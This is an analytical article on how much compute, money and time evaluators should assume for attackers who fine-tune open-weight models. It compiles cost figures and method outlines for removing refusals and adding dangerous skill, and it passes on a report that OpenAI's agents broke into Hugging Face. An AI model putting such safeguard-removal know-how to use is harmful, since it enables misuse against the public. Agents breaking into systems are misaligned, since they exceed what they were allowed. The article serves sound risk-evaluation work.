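# How Much Compute and Time to Assume for Attackers Who Fine-Tune Open-Weight Models

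## How an attacker's compute budget is defined and counted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include the language models gpt-oss from OpenAI, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Llama from Meta. A developer who publishes weights gives up most of the control it would have over a model running on its own machines. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), users can switch off any filter outside the model, train away its safeguards, add harmful skills and share copies, while the developer can neither monitor use centrally nor recall the weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people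 were downloading over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Since releasing a model's weights is irreversible, evaluators sometimes simulate an attacker beforehand by training the model further for harmful use and measuring how dangerous it becomes. The attacker budget is the compute, money and calendar time they allow the simulated attacker. A result such as "the tuned model stayed below the danger threshold" holds for that budget but may not hold for one ten times larger.

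*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attack's result can depend on when training stops. The study applied six published defences against harmful fine-tuning to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then ran the same attack for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it was at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest setting, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. One defence kept harmfulness on one model from exceeding 0.069, but Zloczower and colleagues point out that three passes are also a finite budget and that a longer attack might have broken it. The attacker chooses how long to train after the model is released, when the defender can no longer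 respond.

### Removing refusals and adding capability

Much of the disagreement over budgets comes from people having different attacks in mind. Refusal removal changes a model so that it stops declining harmful requests, without teaching it anything new. Capability training is meant to make the model better at tasks in a dangerous domain. A budget that is more than enough for refusal removal can be far too small for capability training.

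In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) separated refusal removal from capability training when they tested gpt-oss-120b for OpenAI before its release. They call the whole process malicious fine-tuning (MFT). To remove refusals, they added a short stage of training that rewarded compliance. This brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, while the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Capability training took much more work, with biology data that they collected or built, practice with a web browser, and separate hacking exercises in a terminal.

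Benchmark scores can blur the distinction. On one test of long-form biology answers the released gpt-oss scored zero, because it refused to answer, and after the malicious fine-tuning it passed the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues put the gains in biology down partly to vanished refusals and partly to added skill. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusals had hardly been an obstacle, the tuned model stayed below the experts even though the team had built training data for exactly that weakness. So a large jump after a cheap attack may only mean that the model already had the knowledge; it's poor evidence that new skill is cheap to add. (Nor does capability training have to look malicious. Wallace and colleagues note that ordinary training in science or cybersecurity could raise the same dangerous skills as a by-product.)

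Attackers can pursue either aim with several training methods, and the choice of method drives the bill.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts with finished answers, adjusting its parameters so that it imitates those answers. The data exist before the run starts, so the attacker can work out in advance how much compute the run will need.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones. This reduces the memory and therefore the number of GPUs needed, but the full model still has to process every example. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, lists LoRA among the compute-efficient methods that have made tampering more accessible. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA for their attacks.

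In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The improved model then produces the next batch of attempts. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on RL. They briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity and found it had little effect.

### From tokens to GPU-hours and dollars

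Casper and colleagues observe that studies of tampering report its extent in tokens, training steps, compute or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. Three formulas convert most of these figures into one another:

- cost = number of GPUs × hours × hourly price per GPU
- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour, and is the unit in which people rent training time. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so counting FLOPs measures computation independently of hardware and price. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If training uses an example three times, its tokens count three times. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The factor of 6 is the sum of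 about 2 operations per parameter to run a token through the model and about 4 to work backwards and compute the adjustments.

Two examples from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, can be used to check these calculations. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens is counted as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches 6 × parameters × tokens. Another model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. An H100's peak is roughly 990 trillion operations per second at the precision usual for training, so the Commission's figure implies just under 50% utilisation.

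An attacker who fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens needs 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the job takes about 3 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, it costs $9. The weights alone do not fit in a single H100's memory at normal precision, so the attacker might use eight GPUs for about 22 minutes, which is the same 3 GPU-hours.

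Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss send each token through only part of the network, so "parameters" in the formula means active parameters, the ones a given token uses. This gives roughly the right FLOP count, but an estimate of GPU-hours based on it can be far too low, because the GPUs must hold all the parameters in memory.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harmless project to teach two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, shows the size of the error. The smaller model uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token, while the larger uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. In one stage, the team trained both models on pairs of better and worse answers, and the larger model saw only a fifth more pairs. If the answers were of similar length, the formula predicts that the larger model should have taken less than half as many GPU-hours as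 the smaller one. It took 115, compared with 14 for the smaller model, because the team ran out of memory on 16 GPUs and had to spread the job over 32.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more than the formula suggests

In RL, the model generates its own training data during training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the simplest count, adding 2 operations per parameter for each token generated to the usual 6 for training on it, for a total of 8. Many set-ups also run a frozen copy of the starting model over every attempt to keep the trained model from drifting too far, which raises the total to 10 in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 12 for software that makes one more pass to record the model's probabilities before the update. In theory,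 then, RL takes between a third more and twice as much compute per token as supervised fine-tuning.

The actual overhead tends to be larger, partly because some of the generated text is wasted. A popular RL method compares several attempts at the same task. When all of them get the same score, they provide no training signal, although the attacker has already used compute to generate them. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on multi-step tasks and dropped such groups from the updates. Generation, including the repeated reading of earlier context, took 89% of the operations, and training took the other 11%. Applying the factor of 6 to only the tokens that reached training would have counted about a ninth of the computation.

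GPUs are also slow at generating text. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each one. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts generation at 70 to 80% of training time in typical runs, but it is only a quarter of the arithmetic under the 8-operation accounting. Both figures can hold only if the GPUs perform operations roughly 7 to 12 times more slowly during generation than during the rest of training. A utilisation of 40% is therefore a reasonable guess for supervised fine-tuning but much too high for RL.

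The RL stage in *SFT-then-RL* ran for 50 steps, with 128 tasks per step, 8 attempts per task and about 4,200 tokens per attempt, or some 215 million generated tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the factor of 8 gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take 85 GPU-hours if everything ran at 40% utilisation. With generation taking 70 to 80% of the time, the total rises to roughly 210 to 320 GPU-hours, or $600 to $1,000 at the same illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. That range is probably too narrow, because generation's share of the time varies more widely. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on a workload with short answers and cite others who found over 90% on long ones.

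Measured GPU-hours support this. Cheng and colleagues used 47 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning of their smaller model and 441 for RL. They used 107 and 1,256 for the larger model, plus about 775 on three failed RL runs. The larger model's attempts at a task averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and delayed the rest. This is one project with a benign aim, and an attacker's tasks might need shorter or longer attempts. Still, 9 to 12 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning is a better starting guess for RL than the one-third to two times that operation counts suggest.

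Adding GPUs doesn't eliminate the delay caused by slow attempts. In *Fast LLM Post-training*, GPUs on one training trace spent about half their time waiting for the slowest worker, and doubling the GPUs used for generation made the run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. If those GPUs make up most of the bill, an attacker who doubles them to finish sooner pays about 60% more for the same run. Two attackers with the same number of GPU-hours can therefore complete different amounts of training, depending on how long they are willing to wait.

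### Three ways to set the budget

This arithmetic doesn't determine how large a budget an evaluator should give the simulated attacker. Evaluators and researchers have mostly set that budget in one of three ways.

Some base the budget on the cheapest attack that researchers have shown to work, which gives small numbers. Casper and colleagues remark that even when a safeguard resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

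Others estimate how much compute a well-funded attacker could buy. Wallace and colleagues, for example, assumed a skilled team with a seven-figure sum to spend on GPU-hours. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, one million dollars buys about 330,000 GPU-hours, more than 100,000 times the supervised example above.

A third approach sets the budget relative to the compute needed to build a comparable model. European regulators use a similar ratio for a legal purpose. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies a model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In research on tamper resistance, *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes an attacker with far fewer resources than the original developer had. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank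 Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines the condition formally. The attacker's compute must be far less than training an equivalent model from scratch would take, and also far less than the compute needed to distill one by training a new model to imitate the released model's outputs. An attacker with enough compute for either would not need to break the safeguards.

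## The case for assuming a few hundred dollars or less

The argument for assuming a small budget rests on how little it costs to remove a model's refusals. If almost anyone who wants a non-refusing copy can afford to make one, an evaluator should measure how dangerous an open-weight model is without its refusals. An evaluator who spent a million dollars removing them would learn no more than one who spent ten. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people hold the weights.

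Most people who use a stripped model (one whose refusals someone has removed) don't pay for the attack, because they download a copy that someone else stripped and uploaded. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of stripped versions of advanced open-weight models. Whether the first attacker paid $2 or $200 therefore has little effect on how many people get a stripped copy.

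If evaluators assume a small budget, they don't have to estimate how rich attackers are or what GPUs will cost next year, and an outside researcher with one rented GPU can repeat the test. Far more people can spend $200 than $1 million, so far more people could misuse a model that becomes dangerous after $200 of fine-tuning.

### What refusal removal has cost

Most of the dollar figures in circulation come from two studies that are now dated. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked what was then Meta's most capable open-weight model. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, did the same to its successor, Llama 3. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for restricting access to AI by tiers, still cites the 2023 price as evidence that safety training is cheap to reverse.

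More recent studies tend to report hardware or GPU-hours. *Token Buncher* (2025) proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning and lists the compute used in its test attacks. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), of the security company Cracken AI, edited 24 models in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* because they wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking. The largest was Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from Alibaba, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI to see whether refusals had become harder to remove.

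| Study | Model | Hardware | Time | Reported price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1 GPU | not given | under $200, including data | refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% on the study's main test |
| Volkov, 2024 (history) | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | 5 minutes | under $0.50 | far fewer refusals, benchmark scores almost unchanged |
| Volkov, 2024 (history) | Llama 3 8B | 1 T4, free tier | 30 minutes | $0 | refusals removed |
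| Volkov, 2024 (history) | Llama 3 70B | 1 GPU | 45 minutes | under $2.50 | far fewer refusals, benchmark scores almost unchanged |
| *Token Buncher*, 2025 | the study's test models | not given | 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours | none | harmful fine-tuning completed |
| Hadetskyi and colleagues, 2026 | 24 models, 0.6B to 1T | 8 H200s | about 600 GPU-hours for all 24 | none | Kimi K2's cybersecurity refusals fell from 100% to 7% on the team's own prompts; other models varied widely |
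| Young, 2026 | 10 models, 4B to 32B | 1 GPU each | not given | none | newer releases kept from 26 points less to 37 points more refusal than older ones |

The dollar figures don't all cover the same costs. Lermen and colleagues spent their $200 on generating training examples as well as on the GPU, whereas Volkov reused existing examples, some of them from Lermen and colleagues. The drop from $200 to $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model therefore overstates how much cheaper the attack became.

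Volkov also tried faster variants, which cut the run to one minute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion one. He describes the saving as three to five times, which fits the smaller model, but the larger model's time fell by only a third.

At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour from the previous section, each attack in *Token Buncher* costs between $3 and $5.50. Hadetskyi and colleagues' entire study costs $1,800, an average of $75 per model, which covers six edit strengths for each. H200s are newer than the H100s in the earlier examples and may cost more, but doubling the price raises the average only to $150. Kimi K2 surely cost more than a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but no single model can have cost more than the $1,800 total.

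Larger models cost more to fine-tune partly because they need more memory. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, and the team rented eight GPUs, whereas the 2023 and 2024 attacks needed one. At $3 an hour each, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, so $300 buys about twelve hours. That is still a small sum, but an attacker fine-tuning a model this large can no longer use a free account or a gaming computer.

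Some tampering needs no training, so the attacker spends almost nothing on compute. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) used one such attack on this later Moonshot model and raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

There is also a ceiling on what stubborn refusals can cost an attacker. Developers often publish a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse them, alongside the finished one. An attacker who can't break the finished model's refusals can teach the base model to follow instructions and simply leave the refusals out. *Token Buncher* puts this at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, which the paper presents as a reason for attackers to prefer fine-tuning the finished model. It is 270 to 1,400 times as expensive as the paper's own attacks. At $3 per GPU-hour, though, it's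 still only $1,500 to $7,700. So where a base model is available, even a perfect defence of the refusals would only push the price from a few dollars to a few thousand. (The resulting model might be worse than the developer's own, since instruction training also teaches useful behaviour.)

### How reliably the refusals come off

There is strong evidence that refusals can be removed, but the reported percentages need careful reading. Many studies count a refusal when an answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot". Volkov warns that his success rate measures whether the model tries to answer, so a model producing gibberish could score well. He found the harmful answers reasonable at a glance but left a proper comparison of quality to a later version. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers on their main test and added any refusals that phrase matching had missed. The refusal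 rate was 1.9%, including 103 copyright questions, which their training examples did not cover.

Results on newer models depend heavily on the test prompts. After editing, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on Hadetskyi and colleagues' own test, but only from 88% to 51% on prompts from public benchmarks. The team explains that the edited model complied less readily the more requests differed from the examples they had used. Across all 24 models, cybercrime refusals fell by an average of only 15.5 percentage points.

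These figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because the team was trying to remove refusals only in cybersecurity, and an attacker has no reason to be so selective. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that publicly available "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0 to 20% of requests in any domain. Mistral-Large's refusals did not change in their experiment, but they say other tools can remove them, though only across all domains at once.

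Young tested a claim by the developer of one refusal-removal tool that newer models resist the older techniques. Across five pairs of releases, the newer model sometimes kept more of its refusals and sometimes fewer, depending on the model family and the technique. Where it kept more, part of the difference may be that newer models refuse more to begin with. An automatic judge decided what counted as a refusal, and nobody had checked its decisions on edited models' answers against those of human readers. Each model got 100 search attempts, and Young cautions that the results don't show how hard removal would be for someone who kept going. Even for refusals, then, the failure of a cheap attack doesn't settle whether they can be removed.

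One successful cheap attack is enough for copies of the modified model to spread, and later failed attacks don't undo that. This is the best reason to assume that a model's refusals will be removed, even if it has withstood a few attempts. An evaluator who assumes the refusals will hold has to be right about every technique that anyone will try after release.

Spending more on fine-tuning doesn't automatically cover the cheap attacks either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences against harmful fine-tuning using attacks that involved no fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers on one test rose from 2% to 73% under one defence and from 5% to 26% under the other. An attack counted as successful if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered, which raises the measured success rate,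 but ten well-chosen versions achieved 85% of that rate on average. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same kind of weakness in three models of up to 9 billion parameters. An evaluator could spend a million dollars fine-tuning one of these models, find that the defence held, and miss an attack that costs almost nothing.

Safety training can be removed cheaply from closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. The paper concludes that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning access of any kind. It also notes that such attacks use far too little compute to reach any regulatory threshold for a modified model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that closed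 models share the problem but says that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. The $0.20 figure is hard to reconcile with "far cheaper". Irreversibility is the better argument, because a company can still shut down its own fine-tuning service or ban a customer.

Assuming that refusals are absent is compatible with supporting open weights, since supporters may also want to know, before a model is released, what it can do with its refusals removed. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need capable models too. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on closed models had blocked the work as a suspected attack.

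### From absent refusals to dangerous skill

The case for a small budget is sound so far, but it is weaker when people use it to settle the worst case, because they must also assume that a model without refusals is about as dangerous as an attacker can make it.

Let C(b) be the highest score on a test of dangerous skill that an attacker can reach by spending b dollars, and let T be the score at which the developer would consider release too dangerous. C never falls as b grows, because an attacker with more money can always keep the cheaper version. Suppose an evaluator removes the refusals for $100 and measures the result:

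- If C($100) ≥ T, then C(b) ≥ T for every larger budget, and the evaluator can stop.
- If C($100) < T, the result puts no limit on C($1,000,000).

A small budget can therefore show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can't show that the model is safe.

The cost studies provide little evidence about the gap between C($100) and C($1,000,000), because they didn't measure dangerous skill. They used general benchmarks to check that the attack had not damaged the model. Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In Hadetskyi and colleagues' study, the largest loss on MMLU was 0.028, for DeepSeek-V3, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. An unchanged score means that the model kept its existing abilities, and gives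 no reason to think it gained new ones.

Young notes that a model can comply with a harmful request without being competent at the task. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, stripped coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on the size of the model.

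Removing refusals can still be enough when the released model already has the dangerous skill. Kuo and colleagues argue that this is common because models learn a good deal of harmful knowledge in their original training, so attackers often fine-tune to get past refusals rather than to teach the model anything new. Before OpenAI removed its refusals, gpt-oss scored zero on biology answers partly because it was refusing to share what it already knew. If such a model crosses the danger threshold as soon as it starts answering, the developer can decide against release without assuming that attackers have a seven-figure budget.

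Other models fall short because they lack skill. NIST, the US standards agency, tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could develop software exploits that let an attacker run any code on a target. Kimi K3 succeeded in 0 of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20 of 41. If those failures reflect a lack of ability and not refusals, Kimi K3 would still fail with its refusals removed. We can't learn from a $100 attack whether further training in exploit development would change the result.

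Some commentators accept that guardrails can be removed cheaply but still judge particular models to be fairly harmless. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called the guardrails on models like DeepSeek's trivial to remove, but said DeepSeek V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* took a similar view of Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, while warning that this could change. They are right to separate how easily a model's guardrails can be removed from how dangerous the model is. But both articles assess the models' capabilities at release, and neither estimates how much capability an attacker could add.

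The papers on cheap attacks mostly claim less than people infer from them. Lermen and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights. They thought the models of their day posed limited misuse risk but expected later ones to be much more dangerous. They do not propose $200 as the right budget for a worst-case test. Kuo and colleagues call fine-tuning the most expressive class of attack and want evaluators to use it alongside the cheaper ones.

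A small budget is least realistic when the developer has tried to keep the skill out of the model. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified those numbers. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so it retains plenty of skill, which an attacker can reach by removing refusals with Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's near-free bypass. But the bypass doesn't restore the missing 9.5 points. An attacker who wants those has to supply the training that Moonshot left out, and the price of removing refusals doesn't indicate what that training would cost.

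A safeguard against biological misuse has been tested more thoroughly. Researchers at Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the data they used to train models. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* reports that a filtered model withstood 10,000 steps of further training on more than 300 million tokens of such material. That is a much harder test than most refusals survive, but it takes little compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 9 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation, or $27 at the illustrative price.

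## The case for assuming a million dollars or more

A developer who tests a model against $27 or $100 of fine-tuning learns little about an attacker who can spend $1 million. To provide evidence that release is safe, the developer needs to show that C(b) < T (using the previous section's notation) for a budget b that few real attackers will exceed. That result also covers attackers with smaller budgets.

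Supporters of a large budget don't have to claim that million-dollar attackers are common. If a single one of them uploads the result, everyone else gets the added skill for the price of a download, just as they get stripped models today. (An intelligence agency would presumably keep such a model to itself, so the argument fits some attackers better than others.)

The test is also affordable for the companies that would run it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $6.3 million at the illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. A $1 million simulated attack would have added about 16% to that cost. OpenAI also restates its older view that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues put that view into practice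 in their malicious fine-tuning study.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data in the dangerous domain, and a compute budget such as "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This attacker can do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but lacks the expertise and compute to build a comparable model from scratch.

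A seven-figure budget is between $1 million and just under $10 million, which buys 330,000 to 3.3 million GPU-hours at $3 per hour. The top of that range exceeds the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, so an attacker with that much money could pay for the whole training run, which the threat model rules out. The assumption could still be defended on the grounds that such an attacker lacks the know-how, or that the 2.1 million hours cover one successful run but not the experiments and data behind it. But the description makes most sense near the bottom of the range, where the attacker can afford a sixth to a half of the original run.

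Neither the August 2025 paper, including its appendices, nor the model card gives the GPU-hours or dollars that OpenAI spent on its simulated attacks. The card describes the attacker's compute only as a large budget, and in an appendix OpenAI lists future cost estimates as "flagged for follow-up". The paper plots biology scores over the course of training but describes the horizontal axis only as linear in the number of steps. "Seven figures" is therefore the budget of the attacker OpenAI had in mind, and the real runs may have cost that much or far less.

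### What the training added

All the attacks started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Besides the version without refusals, the team trained one model for biology and one for cybersecurity.

The team trained the biology model to use a web browser while answering questions from public and internal biology datasets. They also used the browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product and the laboratory protocols mentioned earlier. They trained the cybersecurity model in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks a deliberately vulnerable program or code to find a hidden string. They held out the professional-level challenges for the final test.

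OpenAI calls its danger threshold High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both domains.

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss against human experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | above the expert baseline of about 20% | lower |
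| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | about level |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab protocols | below the median expert (42%) | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab protocols | below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | lower |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | no human baseline | 3 points lower |
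| Five simulated networks to attack | no human baseline | both 0% without help |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment also included agent tasks and manual probing. According to OpenAI, the tuned model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth in that assessment.

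The biology results are weaker evidence for a large budget than the substantial rise in scores during training suggests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Attackers can remove refusals for a few dollars, and gpt-oss could already browse before the attack, although the team trained it to browse better. The team didn't isolate how much the expensive part of the training contributed. On the long-form questions, which the released model refused to answer, an evaluator with $100 might have measured much of the same increase.

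Fine-tuning raised cybersecurity scores very little. On the professional challenges, the slight increase stayed within the confidence intervals of the original model's scores. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either. The tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

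Wallace and colleagues found that the model's failures mostly reflected general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general skills of this kind, so the team wasn't surprised that training on 264 hacking puzzles didn't fix these weaknesses. For the same reason, the result is hard to apply to newer models. Practice on hacking tasks might help a model more than it helped gpt-oss once that model no longer gives up early or mismanages its tools.

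The team also tried cheaper ways to improve the cybersecurity model. They fine-tuned it on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3, had it reword those solutions in its own style before training, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't raise its score on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

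Retrying is different, because an attacker can buy as many attempts as the budget allows. The paper models the share of challenges solved within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and α accounts for correlation between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way and each one adds less. From the scores they had, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker could afford this when working offline, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. A budget that counts only training GPU-hours leaves out this way of spending money.

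In the August 2025 version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This claim compares gpt-oss with models that were already available, so it depends less on how much the attacker spent than a claim of absolute safety would.

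### Why a well-funded test can still miss

An evaluator measures only the score M from one team's attempt, which is at most C(b), the best score that budget b can buy. A result of M < T is reassuring only if M is close to C(b). Even with a large budget, M may be far below C(b), because the evaluator may have spent the money on the wrong things or not spent it at all.

Wallace and colleagues are open about this and list several ways in which they may have fallen short of the maximum:

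- Their training data were fairly small and incomplete. The hacking set covered cryptography well but had no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.
- They gave the model basic tools. Other researchers have improved results with systems that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of the model.
- They did no further pre-training, the stage in which a model absorbs knowledge from large amounts of text. Restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have added more than reinforcement learning did.

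The shortage of data probably matters most for the budget. If OpenAI had spent just $1 million on the cybersecurity run, that would have been about $3,800 of GPU time for each of the 264 challenges. A model that keeps attempting the same challenges eventually solves some every time and others never, and then has little left to learn from them. It seems unlikely that training on 264 challenges could make good use of $1 million or more. A real attacker with that much money might do better to hire people to write more challenges, but OpenAI stated its attacker's budget in GPU-hours.

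Cost doesn't explain the missing pre-training. By the formula from the first section, training gpt-oss-120b on another 10 billion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, since about 5.1 billion of its parameters are active for each token. That is about 220 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $650. Memory problems can make training this type of model twenty times as expensive, but even then it would cost $13,000, or 1.3% of a million dollars.

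The paper does offer some evidence that this omission was harmless. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, but did not do so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. When the team removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, gpt-oss was not noticeably worse than it at biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not make quick gains by putting the biology data back. This is suggestive, but the models differ in other ways, and the comparison is a better test of halving the ordinary biology data than of restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed. The team evidently wasn't convinced either, because it still lists further pre-training among the possible sources of extra capability.

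The simulated attacker was also stronger than its GPU budget suggests, because OpenAI used its most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques, internal datasets and help from o3. An outsider would have to build or find substitutes for all of these, and the $1 million "in GPU hours" doesn't include that cost. Wallace and colleagues defend the choice by saying they wanted to know what the most sophisticated attackers could do. They also note that assembling some of the biology data takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which they think helps to estimate an upper bound.

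That is a good reason to use the best software available when looking for a worst case, but it means other evaluators can't reproduce the test by matching its budget. A smaller developer could spend the same amount with ordinary tools, get a lower score, and report that its model survived a million-dollar attack. The comparison would be fairer if developers described the training software and data as well as the GPU-hours.

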